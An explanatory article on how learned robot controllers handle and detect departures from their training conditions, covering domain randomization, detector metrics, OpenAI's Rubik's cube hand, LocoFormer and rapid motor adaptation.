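# Detecting when a learned agent's environment departs from its training distribution

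## What it means for the world to differ from training

An agent that learns by trial and error becomes competent in the situations it practised in. Robots usually practise in a simulator, a program that computes how a body and its surroundings move, because simulated falls cause no damage and thousands of copies can train at once. The simulator only approximates the physical world where the agent will work, and the difference between the two is called the sim-to-real gap. Conditions that training covered are called in-distribution, and those it covered hardly or not at all are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. An agent can move from in-distribution to OOD conditions without any outward sign, so engineers have to decide whether to add a way of detecting the change.

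A simple case is a walking robot that carries a heavier load than it did in training. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-legged robot of about 19 kg to walk in simulation, where its body weight varied from 1 kg below normal to 3 kg above. They then attached 15 kg to the real robot's torso. Its body sagged, its steps lost their rhythm, and it failed every trial. In *GRAM*, Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with a 9 kg load on a four-legged robot trained only on simulated flat ground.

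The robot had learned a policy, which is a rule, here a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Each action is six numbers, one per joint, and the policy outputs a new action fifty times a second. The state is the full physical condition of the robot and its surroundings at one instant, including facts that no onboard sensor measures, such as the weight the robot carries. The dynamics determine how the next state depends on the current state and action. They are written *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability of reaching state *s′* after action *a* in state *s*. The load did not change the robot's sensors or its task, but it changed *T*, so joint commands that used to hold the body up no longer did.

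The 3 kg limit was the edge of a range that the experimenters had chosen. In domain randomization, each simulated run draws its physical parameters *ξ* (mass, friction, delays and so on) at random from a set distribution *p*(*ξ*), and training searches for the policy *π* with the best average result *J* over all the draws:

max over *π* of E[ *J*(*π*, *ξ*) ], with *ξ* drawn from *p*(*ξ*)

Developers train agents in randomized simulations in the hope that the real world will fall within the range of variations. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) cites an early success from 2017, when Sadeghi and Levine flew a real quadrotor using a policy trained this way.

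Widening the training range does not always solve the problem. When Dai and colleagues included loads of up to 20 kg in training, the simulated robot settled into a deep crouch and walked on its knees, which kept it stable but made it useless as an upright walker. The range is also limited to what the simulator can represent. As the survey *World Models* (2026) notes, randomization varies the parameters of one fixed physics engine. If that engine treats every part as perfectly rigid, no setting of its parameters will produce a part that bends.

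An agent can still perform well outside its training distribution. The robot in *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained on a flat simulated floor with at most 3 kg of payload, but it kept a proper gait with 5 kg and walked over grass, mud and sand. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) separates the reality gap, which is the difference between two environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in one policy's results between them. A detector that correctly identifies a reality gap may therefore interrupt a robot that is walking well.

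### What can change

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break one step of an agent's life into five factors:

*p*(*s*) · *p*(*o* | *s*) · *p*(*a* | *s*, *o*) · *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *p*(*r* | *s*, *a*, *s′*)

Here *o* is the observation and *r* is the reward, the number the agent is trained to maximise. The state factor is separate only at the start of an episode, because the dynamics produce every later state. Any factor can change while the others stay the same, which gives five kinds of departure.

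| What changed | What no longer matches training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The same state produces a different observation | Dirt on a camera lens |
| Actuators | The machine does not carry out the policy's action as it did in training | A motor that keeps repeating an old command |
| Dynamics | The same state and action lead to a different next state | A 15 kg load; oil on the floor |
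| Starting conditions | Episodes begin in other states | Objects laid out in a new arrangement |
| Goal | The same behaviour deserves a different reward | A user who wants the task done another way |

Actuators fit these categories least neatly. Wibowo and colleagues use the action factor for changes in how hardware runs the policy, such as storing the network at lower numerical precision. A jammed motor is different because the policy issues its usual command but the machine does something else. To someone who has only the log of commands, this looks the same as a change of dynamics, since a normal command in a normal state is followed by the wrong next state.

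The goal can change while sensors and joints behave exactly as in training, in which case a detector that receives only states and actions has no evidence of the change. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023) considers users who want something other than what the training reward encouraged. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulator that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture.

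Sorting changes by kind matters because success against one kind is weak evidence of success against another. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 training methods designed for robustness on 273 combinations of disturbance in *RobustRLlib*. The kind of change a method was designed to handle did not reliably predict where it did well.

### Rare states and changed dynamics

"Out-of-distribution" covers two situations that need different checks. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) call them state-based and environment-based in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. In the state-based kind, the agent reaches a state it encountered too rarely in training. In the environment-based kind, the transition function differs from the one in training, so *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) has a different value for at least some states and actions.

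Unfamiliar states and changed dynamics can each occur without the other. A well-trained pendulum controller rarely lets the pendulum swing at high speed, so a hard shove puts it in a state the controller has seldom encountered, even though gravity, mass and length haven't changed. A model of the pendulum's physics may still predict every next position correctly. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes how detectors that check only whether each step was predictable miss such cases.

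*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tests detectors on nine faults, including one that makes a simulated lunar lander's movement too large whenever the main engine fires, and only then. The lander's position and speed can look ordinary at any given moment because the error lies in the step from one moment to the next, so a check on single states can easily miss it.

A change in dynamics often leads the agent into unfamiliar states. When a robot carries a 15 kg load, for example, the load first changes the dynamics, then the robot sags and soon reaches postures that were rare in its training.

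Researchers disagree about what the terms cover. Prashant and colleagues also count as "state-based" those states whose outcome is inherently random, however often the agent has visited them. Wibowo and colleagues would not call a rare state a distributional shift unless one of their five factors had changed, because an agent can reach new states as it learns. Their definition suits someone diagnosing a fault, but an engineer who must decide whether to trust the next action needs the wider definition, since a policy can act badly in an unfamiliar state even when there is no fault.

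### Why an odd photograph is an easier case

Much of the work on OOD detection began with image classifiers. A detector can judge each image on its own, and the classifier's output has no effect on which image comes next. An agent's actions, however, help produce its later observations, and Mittag and colleagues give this as the reason image methods do not simply carry over to agents.

Small errors can grow when the world differs from training. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) describes a drone that flies through several consecutive gaps. After the first gap, its state can differ substantially from the simulated states it trained on, which makes the next gap harder and increases the mismatch. This explains only some of the crashes. In others, the drone's state after the first gap did not differ significantly from those in simulation, but it still failed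 at the second or third gap. The researchers suspect that the policy's memory of the flight had drifted from what it would have been in simulation.

Another consequence is that normal-looking data can hide a fault. If sensor readings arrive ten steps late, each still correctly describes an earlier state, so checking them one at a time won't reveal the delay. Detecting it requires comparing the readings with the order of events or with the commands the policy has sent in the meantime. Wibowo and colleagues construct an example in which the statistics of the first observations stay exactly the same. A robot starts on the left side of a room 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but its camera image is mirrored, so "left" still appears in 70% of first observations. The fault can become detectable once the robot moves, because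 its movements appear mirrored too.

Faults also persist from one step to the next. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) note that a smudge on a lens distorts a series of readings in the same way. Earlier benchmarks had mostly added fresh random noise at every step or made a fixed change such as altered gravity. Each distorted reading may be only slightly odd, so their method adds up the evidence over many steps, which sharply reduced detection time in their tests.

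### An alarm or an adjustment

A separate detector runs beside the policy. At each step it computes an anomaly score from recent observations, and often actions, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a set level. The detector does not move the robot, so another component has to respond, such as a simpler controller or a routine that parks a self-driving car at the roadside.

Implicit adaptation outputs only actions. The policy has a memory or an internal estimate of current conditions, and its behaviour changes as these change. In rapid motor adaptation (RMA), a method for walking robots, a network compresses the recent history of movement into a latent, a short list of numbers that represents factors such as load and friction. The policy takes this latent as an extra input. When the robot carries a load, its legs can move differently within moments. The network's weights do not change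 after training, and no signal in the system indicates that the conditions are new.

Plain robustness is a third thing: one fixed behaviour that has to serve everywhere. Domain randomization without memory aims at a good average over the training range. Robust reinforcement learning in the strict sense aims at the worst case, and looks for

max over *π* of min over *P* in 𝒫 of *J*(*π*, *P*)

where 𝒫 is a set of possible dynamics. Either way the behaviour is a compromise, because a policy that cannot tell a light load from a heavy one must use the same gait for both. The knee-walking robot shows the cost. When Dai and colleagues trained an RMA policy on the same range of up to 20 kg, it completed 70% of its simulated walking segments under the 15 kg load, against none for plain randomization. The comparison is less lopsided than it looks, since knee-walking counted as failure by rule, and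 the RMA result varied by about 26 percentage points between training runs.

Their own remedy was to record about 30 minutes of the loaded robot's movement, fit a model of the new dynamics to it, and retrain the policy inside that model. The real robot then succeeded in four of five trials. This remedy belongs to neither group. It changes the network's weights and requires someone to know already that the load has changed.

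### How to score an alarm

A detector's threshold is the score at which it raises an alarm. Engineers calibrate it by running the detector on data known to be normal and choosing a level that few of the resulting scores reach. Most detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench* use a high percentile of the normal scores, and one uses the highest score in a held-out normal set.

Suppose a detector for the walking robot gives scores of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 on five normal steps. Then someone adds a load, and the next five steps score 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. Calibration on earlier normal walks set the threshold at 6.

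- The true-positive rate is the share of abnormal cases that raise an alarm. Four of the five loaded steps reach 6, so it is 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that do so. Only the 8 reaches the threshold, so it is 20%.
- Detection delay is the time from the start of the change to the alarm. The first loaded step scores 4 and passes unnoticed, and the second triggers the alarm, a delay of one step.
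- AUROC is the chance that a random abnormal case scores higher than a random normal one. Of the 25 possible pairs, the loaded step has the higher score in 21, so it is 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation 1.0.

Raising the threshold to 9 removes the false alarm, but the true-positive rate falls to 40% and the delay grows to three steps. The AUROC stays at 0.84 because it summarises all thresholds. It is therefore useful for ranking detectors but a poor guide to how one will perform in use. At fifty decisions a second, a false-positive rate of 1% means a false alarm every two seconds on average. Researchers therefore often also report the false-positive rate at a fixed true-positive rate, commonly 95%.

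Prashant and colleagues measured how well their detector identified rare states and altered environments. The detector reconstructs each next state from the one before and uses the reconstruction error as its score. On the lunar lander, its AUROC was 0.85 for rare states and 0.76 for altered environments; on a simulated four-legged "ant", it was 0.94 and 0.81. Rare states were easier to detect in all four environments tested, though the test design may have contributed to the difference. The rare-state test compared clearly rare states with clearly common ones, whereas the altered environments used random values for gravity, mass and other parameters from ranges that mostly included the training value, so some changes may have been tiny.

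Detection measures such as AUROC do not apply to a policy that adapts without raising an alarm. Experimenters judge such a policy by its task performance, such as the share of walks completed or the error in following a commanded speed. A detector's AUROC of 0.94 therefore cannot be compared directly with a robot's success rate of 80%, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

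## A robot hand whose memory infers the physics it meets

In 2019 OpenAI solved a Rubik's cube with a human-like robot hand whose policy had trained only in simulation. The policy had no detector for differences between the real hand and the simulated one, but it did have a memory. The researchers argued that the policy used this memory to infer the physics of each environment from how the cube moved. They also examined what the memory contained, so the case is still useful although the hardware is old.

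In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) gave the hand two tasks, turning a plain block to a series of requested orientations and manipulating a Rubik's cube. For the cube, ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had to carry out the moves. Each move was either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip of the whole cube to bring another face to the top. Each completed goal counted as one success, and a trial ended when the hand dropped the object, ran out of time or reached 50 successes.

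### Training in a widening range of worlds

Ordinary domain randomization requires someone to choose ranges that are neither too narrow nor too wide. Automatic domain randomization, or ADR, starts from a single simulated world and widens the ranges as the policy improves:

1. Every physical parameter starts at one value, taken from calibration against the real hardware.
2. In about half of the simulated runs, the algorithm tests an edge. It picks one parameter at random, sets it to the lowest or highest value in its current range, and draws the other parameters from their own ranges.
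3. It counts the policy's successes in that run and stores the count under that edge.
4. Once an edge has 240 counts, the algorithm averages them. If the average is 20 or more, the edge moves outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, the edge moves inward by the same amount.
5. The remaining runs draw every parameter from its current range and serve purely as practice.

The step of 0.02 is in the algorithm's own units, which a formula converts into physical ones. For cube size, a setting of *λ* multiplies the normal size by *e*^(0.15*λ*), so one step changes the width of a 5.7 cm cube by about 0.17 mm. By the end of training, the cubes ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm wide and from 36 to 158 g, and gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s².

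The researchers measured the breadth of training as the average logarithm of the range widths over all *d* parameters:

breadth = (1/*d*) Σ log(upper edge − lower edge)

The unit is nats per dimension, and a rise of 0.69 means that the geometric mean of the ranges' widths has doubled. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) still uses both the method and the measure, applying them to a simulated hand that turns a large cube.

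Akkaya and colleagues added a second neural network to mimic effects that the simulator leaves out, and they gave it new random weights for every episode. The simulated hand carried out a mixture of the policy's command and the random network's, (1 − *α*) · *a*(policy) + *α* · *a*(random), while the random network also pushed and twisted the pieces of the cube. This prepared the policy for other simulated environments better than training it against an opponent that had learned to make it fail. The researchers attribute this to the greater diversity of the random networks.

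The policy was a recurrent network, meaning that it carries numbers over from one step to the next. Its core was a layer of a type called long short-term memory, or LSTM:

(*h*ₜ, *c*ₜ) = LSTM(*o*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁, *c*ₜ₋₁)

Here *o*ₜ is the current observation, and *h* and *c* are two lists of 1,024 numbers that together form the memory. Learned gates set how much old content to keep and how much new content to add. Every 0.08 seconds the policy received noisy measurements of the fingertips and the cube, together with the goal. It never received the cube's size, mass or friction, or the angles of the hand's joints.

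The reward depended on progress towards the goal, completed goals and drops, but not on how accurately the network estimated the physics. RMA, by contrast, trains its latent on facts available only in the simulator. Akkaya and colleagues expected an estimate to form anyway, because a network of limited size cannot memorise a separate solution for every world. OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), adds that no single fixed behaviour works in all of them. The network therefore has to identify the current world from the cube's movements and act accordingly, which the researchers call emergent meta-learning.

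### Results on the real hand

Each policy had ten trials on the physical hand. The task was to apply one fixed scramble to a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one. The full scramble requires 43 successful moves (26 face turns and 17 flips), and half of it requires 22.

| Training | Breadth | Mean successes | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | at most −0.569 | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
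| ADR, two weeks | −0.084 | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, months ("XL") | 0.467 | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ADR, months ("XXL") | 0.479 | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| XXL, with cameras reading the face angles | 0.479 | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

In the first four rows, sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned. When cameras measured this instead, the same policy achieved less than half as many successes, so a large part of the difficulty was seeing the cube.

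The two-week policies can be compared fairly because they used the same computing power, but neither made much progress on the task. The better policies trained for months while the researchers also changed the simulator and the network, so they differ in more than breadth. XL and XXL have almost the same breadth, and with ten trials each and standard errors of 4.2 and 4.9, the difference between their scores could be chance.

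The block task gives clearer evidence. Two policies trained for the same length of time with the same settings, one on hand-chosen ranges and the other with ADR. In simulation, the policy with hand-chosen ranges did slightly better, averaging 42.5 successes to the ADR policy's 40.5. On the real hand, it averaged 2.7 to the ADR policy's 13.3, so its good results in simulation did not predict its failure there. The longest-trained ADR policy reached 32.0 on the real hand.

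The team also reran a block policy from its 2018 work. The policy had averaged 18.8 successes on the 2018 hardware but now averaged 4.0, presumably because the physical setup had changed.

In the project's most memorable demonstrations, the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket and poked the cube with a plush giraffe. The policy still completed several turns and flips in each condition, though OpenAI acknowledges that it was not "at peak performance". The researchers reported no counts for these demonstrations, so we can't tell how much each disturbance reduced performance. We also can't tell whether memory helped, since a robust policy that did not adapt might have succeeded too.

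### Disturbing the simulated hand

To study the memory, the researchers returned to simulation. In each trial they had the hand flip the cube 50 times and interfered after the 10th and 30th flips, then averaged the results over 10,000 trials. Without interference, the time per flip settled at about four seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first flip took.

In one test, the researchers erased the hand's memory without changing the physics. The next flip took markedly longer, and then flip times fell again. The hand rarely dropped the cube, which was already in a good position. This test is the most direct evidence that the memory held something useful, but it does not identify what, because erasing the memory removes both any estimate of the physics and any record of the movement under way.

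In another test they kept the memory and redrew all the physical parameters. Flip times rose and recovered as before, but the hand failed more often than after a memory wipe. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy kept making movements suited to the old physics, in which case an outdated estimate does more harm than no estimate. Part of the difference may simply be that the new parameters were harder, since the hand had already shown it could handle the old ones by completing ten flips.

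Disabling a random joint had the most lasting effect. Failures jumped and then gradually declined, but the hand never quite caught up with hands that had lost a joint at the outset, which themselves never matched intact hands. The researchers offer two explanations. The memory may have become locked into its earlier content, or the hands damaged from the outset may have done better because they had ten more flips to adjust. OpenAI describes flip times as falling back "to the previous baseline" after a disturbance, which overstates the recovery from a broken joint.

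The timing curves include only trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise, the hardest worlds would drop out partway through, and even a policy that could not adapt would appear to speed up. The times therefore describe only worlds in which the policy succeeded, and the researchers plot failures separately.

### What the memory contained

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activations. For each physical parameter, Akkaya and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the sum *h* + *c* whether the parameter was above or below its average in training. They then tested the probes in new simulated worlds. Probing requires many worlds whose parameters are known, so these results all come from simulation.

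At the start of a trial, the probes did no better than chance. As the hand manipulated the cube, their accuracy rose above 80% for cube size but stayed between 50% and 60% for mass.

A finer probe divided the range of cube sizes into eight equal bins. With no information, the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and each bit gained halves the number of possible bins. In under five seconds, the probe recovered about 0.9 bits from the memory, which is about as much as knowing whether the cube is large or small. This left the equivalent of 2^2.1, or about four, possible bins. The uncertainty then levelled off near 2 bits, even as the hand kept handling the cube. *SleepWalking* (2026) reports a similar build-up in a walking robot, whose memory formed an estimate of the terrain over several contacts with a staircase.

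Policies with broader training had more informative memories. Across four block policies, ordered from narrowest to broadest training, the probe for block size scored 68%, 75%, 79% and 83%. However, the first three were snapshots from a single training run, so among these the broader ones had also trained for longer.

### Why it contained so little

The poor result for mass probably reflects the task. The Rubik's cube policy moved the cube slowly and deliberately, so the cube's weight made little difference to what the fingers had to do. The block policy tossed the block about, which makes excessive force risky, and its memory held more information about mass. Training changes the network only through the reward, so it does nothing to preserve information that never affects an action. But probe accuracy near 50% doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the network may store it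 in a form that a small classifier cannot extract.

Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, give this idea a mathematical form. Let *V*(*x*) be the lowest total cost that a controller can achieve from state *x* onward. Its gradient *λ* = ∇*V*(*x*) measures how much that cost changes when the state shifts slightly. (This *λ* is unrelated to the ADR setting.) If the command *u* affects the motion linearly, through a term *g*(*x*)*u*, the best command is

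*u*\* = the *u* that minimises *c*(*u*) + *u*ᵀ *g*(*x*)ᵀ *λ*

where *c*(*u*) is the cost of effort. The best action depends on the future only through *λ*. Suppose two guesses about hidden conditions lead to the same *λ* and the same *g*(*x*). They then call for the same action, and a memory can merge them without loss.

The theory applies only loosely to the hand, because LSTMs fall outside the class of networks it strictly covers. When Leeftink and colleagues trained policies on reward alone, most memories held no more information about *λ* than a linear readout could get from the state itself. The argument explains why a memory can safely discard information, but it does not show what the hand's memory kept.

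### Adapting without noticing

The hand's behaviour changed with the physics, but that does not mean it detected when the physics lay outside its training range. A working probe classifies a 6.4 cm cube, which is near the top of the trained range, as larger than average. It can at best give the same classification for an 8 cm cube, which no simulation contained. The eight-bin probe has the same limitation because its top bin ends where the training range ends. The researchers also built these probes for their own analysis, and the hand never used them. Its policy produced only joint commands.

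The disturbance tests also do not settle whether the hand can detect an unfamiliar environment. The researchers drew the new physics values from the training ranges, so the flips slowed after a change from one familiar environment to another. First flips are slow in ordinary environments too, so a slow flip is a poor sign of an unfamiliar one.

The team built a monitoring system, separate from the policy, to catch faults. It recorded the robot's sensor readings and raised alerts, so the team could spot problems such as breaking tendons (the cables that move the fingers) in real time.

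Even an exact estimate of the physics would not guarantee good behaviour outside the trained range. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) tests simulated robots that carry loads along narrow beams. With an 8 kg load on an 8 cm beam, within the training range, a policy given the true mass properties succeeded 78.6% of the time, compared with 41.7% for a baseline without them. With loads of 10 to 12 kg, beyond the training range, the policy given the true mass properties succeeded less often, even though that information was still correct.

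Memory can still help in environments that differ from those in training. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) trained a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, on several movement rules one at a time, then tested it on pairs of rules that had not appeared together in training. The model predicted 31.6% of outcomes correctly with no recent experience in its input and 69.3% with 256 recent steps, without any change to its weights.

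The model had more trouble with a kind of rule it had not met in training. In one test world, a gate blocked sideways movement. Recent experience raised the model's overall accuracy but lowered its accuracy on moves that the gate should have stopped, and it often predicted motion straight through the gate. Average accuracy can therefore improve while predictions get worse in the situations that differ from training.

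### A longer memory for walking robots

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) applied the same combination of varied training and memory to walking robots. They note that most earlier walking policies use only a few hundred milliseconds of history; LocoFormer can use about 18 seconds.

It uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which can look up individual past steps instead of compressing them all into one fixed-size list. The network processes time in segments of 128 steps. Each of its six layers extends the memory back by one segment, so together with the current segment it covers 7 × 128 = 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps a second. The network also keeps its memory after the robot falls. In training, a robot makes several attempts in a row and the reward covers all of them, so a failed attempt can provide information for the next.

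Liu and colleagues trained the LocoFormer policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. They then tested it in simulation on ten existing robot models that it had never controlled, and scored the distance covered towards a goal from 0 to 1. LocoFormer averaged 0.96, or 0.98 after five seconds of practice, close to the 0.99 of policies trained for each robot separately. A GRU, a simpler relative of the hand's LSTM, averaged 0.37 after the same training. The two networks differ in architecture, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of a longer memory.

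Another test doubled the randomization ranges. Robots of all four body types stayed upright longer when they had more time to adapt beforehand. If the wider ranges are uniform and centred on the old ones, each parameter has a 50% chance of falling inside its old range. With ten independent parameters, the chance that all of them do is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Nearly every simulated robot would therefore have been outside the training distribution in at least one parameter, but no parameter could be outside its old range by more than half that range's width.

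The tests on real robots departed further from the training conditions. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards and then learned to walk on the other three legs within two to three seconds. When they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven to eight seconds before it found a way to move. According to Skild AI, the company behind LocoFormer, the robot flipped over when it used a controller trained for that one robot. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third. These are individual demonstrations without success rates, and the last one shows that a robot may fall before it adapts.

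When researchers locked the wheels of a rolling robot, it began to walk, and it went back to rolling when they released the wheels. The network, LocoFormer, outputs only actions and, for training, estimates of future reward, so it raises no alarm, although Liu and colleagues write that it "detects" the change. Its internal activity does come to differ by body. In simulation, four types of humanoid produced similar activity in the first second and separate clusters by the fifth. An analyst could use the clusters to tell the bodies apart, but telling them apart does not identify any of them as new.

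### Memories that settle into loops

Probes can show that a memory contains information, but not that the policy uses it. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether policies use what their memory contains. They trained several kinds of recurrent network on mazes and video games, where an agent repeats the same task many times and keeps its memory between attempts. Once an agent had worked out its task, its memory traced a closed loop that repeated with each attempt, and similar routes through a maze produced similar loops.

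The researchers then copied parts of a settled memory into an agent and randomized the rest. When they kept only the components most closely tied to behaviour, the agent skipped exploration and typically reached its goal in about 50 steps instead of 250. Randomizing just those components removed the advantage.

The loops are also stable. Li and colleagues ran pairs of almost identical copies of an agent and its environment and measured the gap *δ* between them at each step. The average of log(*δ*ₜ₊₁ / *δ*ₜ) is negative when the gap shrinks, and equals −0.69 if the gap halves at every step. The average was negative for trained networks, so small disturbances died away, and positive for untrained networks.

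This stability helps an agent carry on after a knock, but it may make a small, lasting difference harder to detect in the memory, because the network damps the traces that difference leaves. It could also be one way for a memory to become locked in, which Akkaya and colleagues suspected had happened after the joint broke. No one has directly tested either possibility yet. Li and colleagues did not study robots, and the regular restarts in their tasks help drive the loops, so a machine that works without restarts may behave differently.

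## Walking robots that estimate hidden conditions from recent movement

The Rubik's cube hand learned to estimate its physics only because doing so helped it earn reward. Developers of walking robots usually train the estimate directly. A simulator has exact values for the friction under each foot and the load on the robot's back, so developers can use them as the correct answers when training a network to infer these conditions from movement. Engineers call such values privileged information because they are available in the simulator but not on the real robot.

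In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in two stages. Training a policy directly on the robot's own sensors had failed because the reward gave too little guidance. They therefore first trained a teacher policy with privileged information, namely exact knowledge of the terrain and of the robot's contact with it, which made learning fast. They then trained a student policy, the one that runs on the real robot, to imitate the teacher using only a history of joint and body-motion readings.

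Conventional controllers for walking robots estimate whether a foot has touched down or slipped, often by comparing a signal with a hand-tuned threshold, and then trigger a reflex. According to Lee and colleagues, these estimates can become erratic in mud, snow or vegetation. Their student has no slip or contact detector, yet it lifts a trapped foot higher to clear the obstacle. It also climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm with a 10 kg load, 22.7% of the robot's weight, although training included no such load. A conventional controller carrying the same load did not climb any steps.

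### RMA's two training phases

Rapid motor adaptation (RMA) uses one network to control walking and another to estimate the conditions. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed it on the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg and has three motors in each leg.

In the first phase, the simulator supplies a list *e* of 17 privileged numbers: the mass and position of the load (three numbers), the strength of each motor (twelve), the friction and the local terrain height. An encoder network *μ* compresses the list into a latent *z* of eight numbers. The walking network, called the base policy *π*, takes this latent together with the current state *x* and the previous action:

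*z*ₜ = *μ*(*e*ₜ)

*a*ₜ = *π*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ)

The state is 30 numbers the robot can measure: joint angles and speeds, body tilt, and which feet are touching the ground. The action is a target angle for each of the 12 joints.

Reinforcement learning trains *μ* and *π* together. The reward favours walking forward at up to 0.35 m/s and penalises wasted effort, jerky movement and hard footfalls. The simulated robot learned to stay in place when the penalties started at full strength, so the researchers started with weak penalties and strengthened them gradually. Because the reward also shapes the encoder, the latent tends to distinguish conditions that require different ways of walking. This phase took 1.2 billion simulated steps, or about a day on a desktop computer with one graphics processor.

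The real robot has no access to *e*, so it cannot compute *z*. In the second phase, an adaptation module *φ* learns to estimate *z* from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

*ẑ*ₜ = *φ*(*x*ₜ₋₅₀ … *x*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₅₀ … *a*ₜ₋₁)

This can work because a joint's actual movement differs from the commanded movement, and the difference depends on the load, the friction and the other hidden conditions. In simulation the true latent is available for comparison, so training simply reduces the squared error:

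loss = ‖*ẑ*ₜ − *z*ₜ‖²

The base policy stays fixed during this phase, which takes another 80 million steps, or about three hours.

If the base policy received the true latent while the researchers collected the module's training data, the robot would walk well nearly all the time, and the module would learn nothing about the stumbles that its own errors cause. Kumar and colleagues therefore had the policy act on the module's estimates from the start, when the module's weights were still random. They trained the module on the resulting movements, paired with the true latents, and repeated the process. *Feeling Through the Load* (2026), which studies four-legged robots that carry loads, trains the module in two steps. The policy acts on the true latent while the module first learns, then switches to the module's estimates while the module continues to learn.

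On the real robot, the base policy produces an action 100 times a second and the module updates the latent about 10 times a second. Between updates, the policy uses the latest estimate. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single network that produced actions directly from the whole history. It walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation, and the robot's small computer could run it only 10 times a second.

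### How much the estimate helps

Kumar and colleagues compared six versions in simulation, running each 3,000 times. Conditions changed at random during each run, about once a second on average.

| What the policy uses | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| The true latent | 76.2% |
| RMA's estimated latent | 73.5% |
| No latent, trained with domain randomization | 62.4% |
| Estimates of the 17 physical numbers | 56.5% |
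| RMA with its adaptation module switched off | 52.1% |
| A latent found by trial and error in the new conditions | 41.7% |

RMA scored within three percentage points of the policy given the true latent, so errors in its estimate reduced performance only slightly. The policy that used estimates of the physical quantities did worse than one with no estimate at all, and the researchers conclude that identifying these quantities is both difficult and unnecessary. The trial-and-error method was unlikely to do well in this test because it needed 40,000 steps of practice while conditions kept changing.

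These results mostly concern conditions covered in training. Training loads went up to 6 kg and test loads up to 7 kg, so if the test loads were spread evenly, only one in seven was heavier than any in training.

In trials on the real robot, RMA carried up to 12 kg, which is the robot's own weight and twice the heaviest load in training. The researchers describe its success rate as high. The manufacturer's controller began to perform worse at 8 kg. With the adaptation module switched off, the robot rarely fell under loads above 8 kg, but it did not move forward. RMA also crossed a foam mattress in every trial and stepped down from a height of 15 cm in 80% of trials. With plastic covering its feet, the robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of trials. Outdoors, it descended steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although training had included no stairs.

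The indoor results come from about five trials per condition. A robot with a 55% success rate would still complete all five about one time in twenty, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison with the module switched off is more informative because both cases used the same base policy.

### A latent that moves when the robot slips

Kumar and colleagues plotted two of the latent's eight numbers during one crossing of the oily sheet. The robot began to slip after about two seconds, and both numbers changed. The rhythm of its steps then roughly recovered, while the force in its knee settled at a higher level. The two numbers did not return to their old values, which is consistent with the floor still being slippery. In another trial, the researchers threw a 5 kg load onto the robot's back as it walked, and two other numbers jumped.

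The researchers write that the module "detected" the slip and the load. The latent clearly responded to both, but the researchers set no alarm threshold, and plots of single trials cannot give a false-positive rate. The 5 kg load was also within the training range, so the jump marked a change between two conditions covered in training.

Engineers can use such a latent to build an alarm. The review *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes systems that smooth the latent over time and reset it when it jumps by more than a set amount. Some also reset it when a prediction error exceeds a threshold. These checks are simple change detectors, but they only restart the estimate and do not alert an operator or another component.

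### A gate on the terrain map

The robots described so far were blind and could find a step only by touching it. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave ANYmal a map of the ground's height, built from laser scanner or depth camera data. The map let the robot lift its feet before reaching an obstacle, but it also introduced new errors. A reflective floor can appear as a trench, and an overhanging branch as a tall obstacle. Deep snow can look like solid ground or leave the map empty. When the feet slip, the robot misjudges its own position and the whole map shifts.

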